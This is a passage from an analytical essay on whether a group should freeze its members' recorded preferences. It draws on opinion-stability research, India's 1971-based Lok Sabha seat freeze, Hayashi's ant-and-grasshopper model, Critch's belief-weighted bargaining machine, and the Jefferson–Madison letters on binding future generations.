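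Updating a fairly recent record gains little on most questions. Kiley and Vaisey found that people's answers from two years ago were hardly better at predicting their present views than their answers from four years ago. Moving the reference date forward every two years would therefore give schemers new opportunities for almost no benefit.

The item with the strongest evidence of lasting change was confidence in the people running the executive branch of the federal government, mainly because a new president meant that people were now answering about somebody else. In the round of interviews where a new president took office between the first and second answers, φ was 0.95. When Barack Obama was in office throughout, it was 0.57. An option on a group's menu can also change. If Y is a bridge and its price has doubled since the reference date, Ann's frozen value of 0.7 was for the cheaper bridge.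 The group should record what Y was when Ann valued it, and ask her again if Y changes.

Of all the political questions, party identification showed the most lasting change, and people seemed to be changing party to match a political outlook that stayed much the same. This supports Justice Powell's complaint about New York, which had frozen one of the few political attributes that adults change permanently.

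The amount of lasting change also depended on age for 22 of the items, and on most of these younger people changed more. People in their twenties could still shift in whether they called themselves liberal or conservative, but Kiley and Vaisey found no lasting change in this after 30. Older people changed more on eight items, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people may not think about until it affects them. At least on politics, a freeze therefore ignores more real change in a member who was 22 on the reference date than in one who was 45.

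### Marriage and marijuana

In 1972, over 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Change on that scale can come from people changing their minds or from old people dying and young people taking their place. Kiley and Vaisey think the second accounts for most of the change on most subjects.

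Gay rights were an exception. All six questions about them showed lasting change within individuals, and same-sex marriage showed more than any other item in its group. Between 2006 and 2014 leading Democrats, including Obama, endorsed same-sex marriage, and some leading Republicans followed. Kiley and Vaisey think this public attention led more people than usual to reconsider. Opinion on legalising marijuana also shifted considerably in those years, but individuals mostly kept their views and the shift came from new generations.

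Suppose a club had frozen its members' preferences in 2006 and admitted nobody since. By 2014 its record on marijuana would still have been almost accurate, but its record on same-sex marriage would have been wrong for some members. It would have been hard to predict in 2006 which record would go out of date. A constant 2 per cent a year is therefore a poor description of any single issue. On most issues *q* would barely move for decades, and on a few it would jump within a few years.

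In a group that does admit new members, generational replacement creates a larger problem. If a country's adults are evenly spread between the ages of 18 and 78 and everyone dies at 78, then 18 years after the reference date, 30 per cent of adults will have come of age since that date. If between 0.5 and 1 per cent of people change their minds about a typical question each year, 9 to 17 per cent of the remaining adults will have done so, or 6 to 12 per cent of all adults. A freeze on both preferences and membership would get these people's wishes wrong and leave out the new 30 per cent.

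So the same freeze is much easier to defend for a married couple or a small partnership than for a country. A country could reduce the problem by giving each person their own reference date, such as their eighteenth birthday. Views on abortion, race and gender seem mostly settled by then, though political outlook often isn't. But everyone would know that date years ahead, and a faction could gain weight by raising more children who share its views, though this would take at least 18 years.

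### Changing one's mind when ill

Views about public questions may be steadier than wishes about one's own life. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, researchers asked 82 frail older people how important six things were to them, then again after 12 and 24 weeks. Among those with complete answers, only 61 per cent gave a stable rating to extending life, while at least 80 per cent did for each of the other five, such as being comfortable and staying independent.

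On the question of living longer, 39 per cent changed their rating within six months, while under 2 per cent made a lasting change in their views on abortion law in two years. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 39 per cent includes anyone whose rating moved at any point, even if it moved back. The systematic review *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* also counts any change that occurs at least once. Some of the 39 per cent will have changed only temporarily, so the figure can't serve as *q* without a correction like Kiley and Vaisey's. The six-month study was also small, with 64 participants left by the end.

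The group's overall figures changed much less than its members' individual ratings. The share who rated extending life as important went from 43 per cent to 32 per cent and then to 39 per cent, because many individual changes cancelled out. For the same reason, a large group that adds up its members' preferences can be wrong about many of them and still choose correctly. A doctor following one patient's old instructions can't rely on errors cancelling out, which is partly why advance directives are so disputed. Ann and Ben's group can rely on it only slightly more, since it has only two members.

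### Signing up to a freeze

People who agree to a freeze have to guess how much they will change, and they may guess too low. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) measured the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, and asked them how much they had changed in the past decade, how much they expected to change in the next, or both. Young, middle-aged and older people all believed they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. Older people reported more change than younger people predicted for the same years of life, so either the younger people underestimated how much they would change or the older people overestimated how much they had changed.

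They may well have been. Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of their former selves, not on data about actual change. Someone who exaggerates how much they changed over the past ten years will seem to underestimate how much they will change over the next ten, even if their forecast is perfect.

A better test compares forecasts with what happens. Harris and Busseri (2020), in *Life Satisfaction and the 'End of History Illusion'*, defend an earlier study of theirs that did this. It used a survey that had questioned American adults three times, about nine years apart. In the second wave, people rated how satisfied they had been with their lives ten years before and how satisfied they expected to be ten years later. Harris and Busseri compared these ratings with the ones the same people gave in the first and third waves.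 Most had forecast their future satisfaction accurately or had expected too much change. Quoidbach and colleagues replied that Harris and Busseri had looked at average trends instead of differences between individuals.

Even if Harris and Busseri are right, satisfaction isn't the same as preference. A woman may be equally happy at 40 and at 50 but want quite different things. Kiley and Vaisey's results are more relevant, and they make Jarrett's objection more plausible, since adults' recorded views changed so little. But Kiley and Vaisey say their data don't cover matters such as taste in music. The man who went off rock and roll before his birthday might be one of many people who change their tastes but keep their politics.

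Underestimating how much people change would make a freeze seem like the better rule for longer than it is. Suppose Ann thinks she has a 1 per cent chance of changing her mind each year, and the true figure is 2 per cent. With *g* at 30 per cent, she will think a freeze is the better rule for 35 years, when it is better for only 17. She could sincerely agree to it and be bound by it for 18 years too long. A veil of ignorance wouldn't help, because people behind it can share the same illusion about how much anybody changes.

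Members should therefore base the length of a freeze on how far the recorded preferences of similar people have moved, on similar questions and over a similar period, rather than on how much they expect to change themselves. If no such records exist, an end date is a sensible precaution. Schemers will aim for that date, as New York's campaigners did, but if it is 15 years away, most people will have little reason to start early.

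### India's seats of 1971

For fifty years India has frozen the weight each state gets in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, though it hasn't frozen preferences. The constitution requires seats to be redivided among the states after each census. In 1976 the government suspended this and kept each state's number of seats tied to the 1971 census. According to The Better India's *We Broke Down the Delimitation Bill So Simply* (2026), this was meant to keep states from losing seats because they had worked to slow their population growth. In 2001 parliament extended the freeze until the first census after 2026.

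India had about 550 million people in 1971 and now has more than 1.4 billion, so the average seat has gone from about 1 million people to about 2.6 million. The increase varied widely by state. Voice of Sikkim's *Delimitation Bill 2026* (2026) gives figures from PRS Legislative Research for the seats each state would hold if the present 543 were allocated by the 2011 census. Dividing each figure by the state's actual number of seats gives its people per seat in 2011, relative to the national average.

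| State | Seats held | Seats due on the 2011 census | People per seat (national average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 25 | 30 | 1.20 |
| Bihar | 40 | 46 | 1.15 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 80 | 89 | 1.11 |
| Tamil Nadu | 39 | 32 | 0.82 |
| Kerala | 20 | 15 | 0.75 |

A seat in Rajasthan thus had about 1.6 times as many people as one in Kerala. The differences between states have probably grown since. National Herald's *Delimitation explainer* (2026) assumes a population of 1.45 billion for India and 270 million for Uttar Pradesh. Uttar Pradesh would then have 3.4 million people per seat and the country as a whole 2.7 million, a gap of 26 per cent, compared with 11 per cent in the 2011 census. These population figures remain assumptions until India completes its next census, which will count people as of 1 March 2027.

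As the freeze neared its end, the states that had gained from it asked for more time. *Southern States Reject Population Formula, Seek GDP-Based Representation* (Mohan, 2025) reports that a meeting led by Tamil Nadu's chief minister, M. K. Stalin, demanded a 25-year extension. Stalin said that his state could otherwise lose at least eight seats. In April 2026 the government proposed to allocate seats using the latest published census, but the constitutional amendment it needed failed to win a two-thirds majority.

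Its second attempt, a new amendment, raises every state's seats by 50 per cent. Mint's *Rajya Sabha Passes Delimitation Bill with 177 Votes in Favour* (2026) reports that it leaves the division of seats among states tied to 1971 until 2051. Stalin's party supported the amendment after he got written commitments on both points. It passed the Lok Sabha by 363 to 166 on 1 December 2026 and the upper house by 177 to 65 two days later. It wasn't yet law on 5 December because at least 14 of the 28 state legislatures still had to ratify it before the president could give her assent, according to ETV Bharat's *After Parliament Nod, RS Secretariat Asks States To Ratify Constitution 132nd Amendment* (2026).

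If it takes effect, the average seat will have a third fewer people, but the ratios in the table will stay the same. Outlook India's *More Seats, New Constituencies* (2026) explains that officials will redraw the boundaries within each state using the latest published census. That should even out the populations of constituencies in the same state, without reducing the difference between Rajasthan and Kerala.

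The Indian freeze makes some sense as a defence against gaming. Few parents have a child to win their state a seat, but a state government could neglect family planning if a larger population brought it more power. The freeze removed that reward. The states' populations still grew at very different rates, so most of what the freeze ignores is probably births and migration that had nothing to do with parliament. In the terms of Ann's case, *q* was large, whatever *g* was. Nobody can observe how the states would have behaved without the freeze. In March 2025, as the freeze neared its end, the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh was urging young couples to have more children. But he was also worried about his state's falling fertility rate, so seats may have had little to do with his appeal.

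India's arrangement is gentler than a freeze on preferences. A young voter in Rajasthan can vote for whatever she wants now, but her vote counts for less than a vote in Kerala. If the new date holds, the youngest adults in the 1971 census will be 98 when it arrives, and almost everyone voting by then will have been born after the census that sets the weight of their votes.

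## Will people keep to weights they no longer accept?

India's states can't easily abandon the 1971 weights, because the constitution sets them and changing it takes a two-thirds majority. A family or committee usually has no comparably strong way to hold members to an old agreement, and eventually a member will want a new one.

In the coin toss over a large and a small prize, Ann and Ben each expect 50 if they agree beforehand to choose whichever prize is worth more, compared with 26 if they bargain after the toss. But once the coin has landed, the loser gets nothing under the agreement and would expect 2 from a new bargain. If both foresee that the loser will manage to reopen the deal, each expects only 26 again. They therefore gain from agreeing early only if they trust each other to keep the agreement.

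The parties behind John Rawls's veil assume that everyone will comply fully with the principles they choose, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*. This assumption removes much of the problem, but Rawls also thought the parties should avoid promises they might be unable to keep. *The Strains of Commitment* quotes his view that people who make an agreement must be able to honour it even if the worst happens. By that standard, Ann can agree to weights that might give her Y instead of X, but she should refuse weights that might take away her freedom for the sake of a larger total, because she probably wouldn't keep to them.

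People are also more likely to keep to the weights if they really agreed to them. *The Original Position*, an essay on Rawls's argument, observes that if a group has contracted to settle its disputes in a certain way, the contract is itself a reason to do so, whatever led people to sign it. People who only act as if they had agreed, as in an updateless compromise, have no promise to appeal to.

Economists distinguish three degrees of commitment in couples, which *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply* (2026) defines by how each spouse's weight in joint decisions changes. Under full commitment, the weight never changes. Under no commitment, it depends only on current news about things like wages and wealth. Under limited commitment, the couple start from the previous weight and adjust it for the news. A group that fixes its weights hopes for full commitment but may well get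 limited commitment.

### When both members want out

Suppose Ben lives with Y for some years and honestly comes to prefer X. Ann preferred X all along, so they now agree, but the outcome under their frozen preferences is still Y.

| | Ann's X, Y, Z | Ben's X, Y, Z | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On record | 1, 0.7, 0 | 0.5, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Now | 1, 0.7, 0 | 1, 0.6, 0 | 2 | 1.3 |

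Judged by the two members' present preferences, the group loses 0.7 each time it chooses Y, and neither member gains from it. Kulkarni and Neth's condition is that a group should follow its members when they all agree. A freeze meets this condition for the preferences on record, but can violate it for the preferences people have now.

The group can repair this by letting its members override the frozen choice whenever they all agree. Members still can't gain weight by changing what they want. Ann would have voted for X anyway, so she gains nothing by coming to detest Y. She needs Ben's consent, and he can refuse it as long as he prefers Y, however strongly she feels.

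Overriding one decision is easier than replacing the whole record of preferences with one from a new date. New records would also affect later decisions, so a member who expected to do worse in those might veto the new date even though he wanted X today.

Ann can still gain by changing what she wants if she and Ben would both accept more than one change. Suppose a new option, W, appears, and they each prefer X and W to Y. Ann likes X best and Ben likes W best. If Ann talks herself into liking W less than Y, X is the only change that both will accept. This is Armstrong's trick again, with the frozen choice as the default. Ben's veto limits the damage, because he still gets something he prefers to Y. If Ben also talks himself into liking X less than Y, neither change passes and Y stays in place.

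The veto protects Ben less if Ann can leave. Suppose either member can quit, which leaves both with Z, and Ben's preferences haven't changed. Ann originally valued X at 10, Y at 7 and Z at 0, but she has grown so content with Z that she now values it at 8 on the same scale. She would rather quit than accept Y, so her threat to leave is credible. Ben values X at 0.5 and Z at 0, so he votes for X to keep her from quitting. The amendment is unanimous, but Ann got it by changing what she wants, which would have gained her nothing under the frozen scale if she couldn't leave.

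Large groups rarely agree unanimously, even when nobody votes strategically. If each member independently has a 95 per cent chance of having come to prefer X, a committee of 20 will be unanimous 36 per cent of the time, and a club of 100 less than 1 per cent of the time. If only nine tenths of the members must agree, the change passes about 92 per cent of the time in the committee and 99 per cent in the club. As long as each member has one vote and the only choice is between X and Y, Ann still can't gain by disliking Y more. But the few who still want Y lose their veto, and Ann has a reason to enrol her cousins to add votes for X.

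### What the ant is owed

A unanimous vote settles a dispute using only what people want now, but Hayashi (2011) argues in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions* that when people disagree, a fair judgement may have to take the past into account. His example is Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In an ancient version, the ant refuses to feed the starving insect that sang all summer. In Disney's version, the ants take the grasshopper in, feed him and let him play his fiddle.

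In Hayashi's model, an ant and a grasshopper each start the summer with two units of food and can store some for the winter. The ant eats one unit and saves the other, while the grasshopper eats both. Someone who looked only at the winter would see two hungry animals and one unit of food, and would probably split it equally. The ant would then have eaten 1.5 units over the year and the grasshopper 2.5, which nobody planning in the summer would have thought fair.

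The ant's claim is hard to defend without mentioning the summer. Hayashi points out that saying the ant cares more about eating in winter means only that it would give up more summer food for winter food. That defence therefore relies on the preferences the animals had before winter came.

Hayashi doesn't conclude that a group should simply carry out its old plans, which would make it a "slave" of the past. He sets two requirements. A later judgement must not contradict an earlier one about the same situation, and it must satisfy the same principles of fairness in its own right. If all members discount the future at the same rate, only two kinds of rule meet these requirements along with his other conditions. One adds up utilities with weights that never change, and ignores the past. The other cares about equality and updates the weights, so that

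member's new weight is proportional to starting weight × e^(−λ × utility the member has already had),

where λ is a positive number that measures the concern for equality, and past utilities are discounted to the starting date.

Suppose each unit of food gives one unit of utility, the animals start with equal weights and λ is 1. After the summer, the ant's weight is 0.73 and the grasshopper's is 0.27. The rule then gives the ant all of the last unit, so each animal has eaten two by the end. (Hayashi's proof needs at least three members, but the formula works the same way for two.) The first kind of rule, with equal weights, would rank every way of dividing the food equally.

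Hayashi's other example, taken from the economist Mark Machina, concerns people who want to renegotiate after losing. A mother has one treat and two children, and thinks it fairest to toss a coin. Benjamin loses. He reminds her that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and demands another toss. She tells him that he had his chance. If she gave in, his chance of getting the treat would have been three in four from the start. Someone who looked only at the present would see the same two children and the same treat, and would have no reason to refuse him. The coin toss that Ann and Ben agreed on needs the same defence, that the loser has already had a chance.

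Miyagishima (2023), citing Hayashi's work, argues that ignoring history may suit an individual but isn't necessarily desirable for a society. Even when a rule has no concern for equality, staying consistent over time can mean letting the weights change with history. If members discount the future at different rates, Hayashi's consistent sum gives the patient ones more and more weight. Suppose that Ann and Ben start with equal weights, and that Ann values each period 0.9 times as much as the one before, while Ben values it 0.8 times as much. After ten periods, Ann has 76 per cent of the weight.

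The members in Hayashi's model don't change what they want. His argument gives a group a reason to remember what people wanted and received, but no reason to ignore Ann's new view of Y. His egalitarian rule would also give her a new reason to change. If she got Y and her utility from it was 0.3 instead of 0.7, her later weight relative to Ben's would be about 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been, with λ at 1. A group that used this rule would have to measure her past utility by her frozen preferences to remove that incentive.

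### Weights that follow the better forecaster

The argument for a single fixed rate between Ann's units and Ben's assumed that they agree about the odds. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, drops that assumption. He considers two parties, perhaps people or countries, who build a machine to act for both. They know their beliefs about the world differ and have stopped trying to convince each other. They want an efficient plan, meaning one that can't be changed to give one party more expected utility without giving the other less, when each party judges by its own beliefs.

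In an efficient plan, the machine always picks the action *a* that maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁ | *a*] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂ | *a*].

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. P₁(observations) is the probability the first party originally assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, given the machine's past actions. E₁[U₁ | *a*] is the utility the first party expects from action *a* after updating on those observations. The second party's terms work the same way. The machine therefore multiplies each party's starting weight by how well that party's original beliefs predicted what happened.

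In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If they split the cake whatever happens, each gets 20. If they agree to give the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

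If they start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their weights are then in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets it. Critch proves that no machine with fixed weights can give both of them an expected 27. The cake's colour wouldn't change how such a machine scored the options, and even if it used the colour to break ties, one of them could expect no more than 20.

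Alice and Bob have in effect made a bet on terms they fixed in advance. Alice now has nine times as much influence as Bob, although neither has changed what they want. If they shared the same beliefs, they would always assign the same probabilities and the weights would stay constant, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Hayashi had already derived weights of this form for groups that add up utilities but disagree about probabilities.

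If an agreement shifts weight towards members whose predictions prove more accurate, a member's influence may almost disappear even though the terms stay the same. Suppose that ten events in a row happen, each of which Alice thought 60 per cent likely and Bob 40 per cent. Her weight relative to his will be about 58 times what it was at the start. Bob agreed to terms that allowed this, but he may be unwilling to accept it once it happens. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, note that such contracts help only if people remain willing to uphold them after the bets implicit in them have been settled. Bob can't get out through a unanimous amendment, because Alice would veto it.

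Critch's result also doesn't determine the starting weights, since a machine that ignored Bob completely would be efficient too. The result doesn't make people honest either, and Critch lists the incentive to misstate one's beliefs as an unsolved problem.

### Laws that outlive their makers

Ann, Ben, Alice and Bob agreed to their own terms, but most people live under rules that others made before they came of age. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another, and answered that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". He meant that the living may use the earth and enjoy what it produces, and that the dead have no rights over it.

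Jefferson then used a table of deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon to work out how long a law could last. He calculated that half of the people aged 21 or over at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. Since most of the adults who had made a law would be dead after that, he concluded that every law and constitution expires at 19 years, and that no nation can validly take on debts for longer.

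People now live longer, so with adults spread evenly between 18 and 78, as assumed earlier, the limit would be 30 years. India's freeze began in 1976 and parliament renewed it 25 years later, in 2001, so its first term stayed within that limit. But the parliament that votes on whether to keep the old weights is elected under them.

Jefferson anticipated the objection that a new generation can repeal any law it dislikes. He thought laws should still expire automatically, because the people can't all assemble to repeal them, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery obstruct repeal.

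Jefferson's argument is about people who arrive later, not people who change their minds. He first imagines a generation that turns 21 on a single day and dies 34 years later, and he lets it bind itself for all 34 years. So his principle gives Ann no way out of weights that she accepted at 21 and resents at 40. It could help her only if her earlier self counted as a different person, which Pettigrew's view of a person as a group of selves might suggest.

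Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He granted that the living have a claim to the earth in its natural state, but he thought that people who benefit from improvements made by the dead owe something in return. Some debts, such as those a country takes on to repel an invasion, also serve people not yet born. Such obligations resemble Roshni's debt to her grandmother. Madison's argument gives newcomers a reason to honour them, but only up to the value of what they received.

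Madison's other objections were mostly practical. A constitution that expired regularly would lose the respect that comes with age, and might leave a country with no government if nobody renewed it in time. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, because the laws protecting it might lapse. He also feared that regular revision would create new factions. A group that re-bases on a known date has the same problem.

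The only solution he saw to these problems was to treat people who don't object to an established law as having accepted it. Otherwise, he argued, nobody who grew up in a society would be bound by its majority without expressly agreeing to be. This deals with newcomers who keep quiet, but it does less to justify binding those who protest. It is also a weak argument against Ann, who agreed expressly but has since changed her mind. If she protests, the group can't treat her as having renewed her consent and has to rely on her original promise.

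Madison added that the majority's right to bind the minority comes from an agreement, so a constitution can require more than a majority. This allows rules that make change slow but possible. In Michigan, voters must decide every 16 years whether to call a convention to revise the state's constitution, according to CBS News' *Michigan voters to decide on state constitutional convention. Here's what that means* (2026). The old constitution continues unless voters call a convention, elect delegates, and then approve the delegates' draft.

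This meets Jefferson's complaint about repeal, because no faction in the legislature can keep the question off the ballot. It also avoids the gap in government that Madison warned of. But the result can depend on how the state counts voters who skip the question. Before the 1960s many did, so a majority of those who answered could fall short of a majority of everyone who voted in the election. A 1960 voter initiative changed the rule so that only those who answered would count. Voters approved a convention the next year, which produced the constitution of 1963.

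Michigan voters have refused to call a constitutional convention the last four times they were asked. WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026) reports that 75.6 per cent were voting no with 16 per cent of the ballots counted, after earlier refusals in 1978, 1994 and 2010. Four refusals are better evidence of consent than silence, but some voters may dislike the constitution and fear a convention more. New York asks its voters the same question every 20 years. Newsday's *Constitutional convention voted down* reports opponents' warnings that rich special interests could use a convention to undermine existing rights, much as Madison had worried about factions.

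A group could treat re-basing the same way, by voting at long intervals on whether to replace its old record and keeping the record unless enough members agree. Members would know the date of the vote, but anyone who changed their preferences beforehand would gain only if the group voted yes. With the figures used earlier, Ann changes early only if she thinks the chance of a new date is better than one in three, or one in ten if she can go back to liking Y straight afterwards. Michigan's voters have said yes in one of five votes since 1961. At that rate, a temporary change would be worthwhile for Ann, but a lasting one would not.
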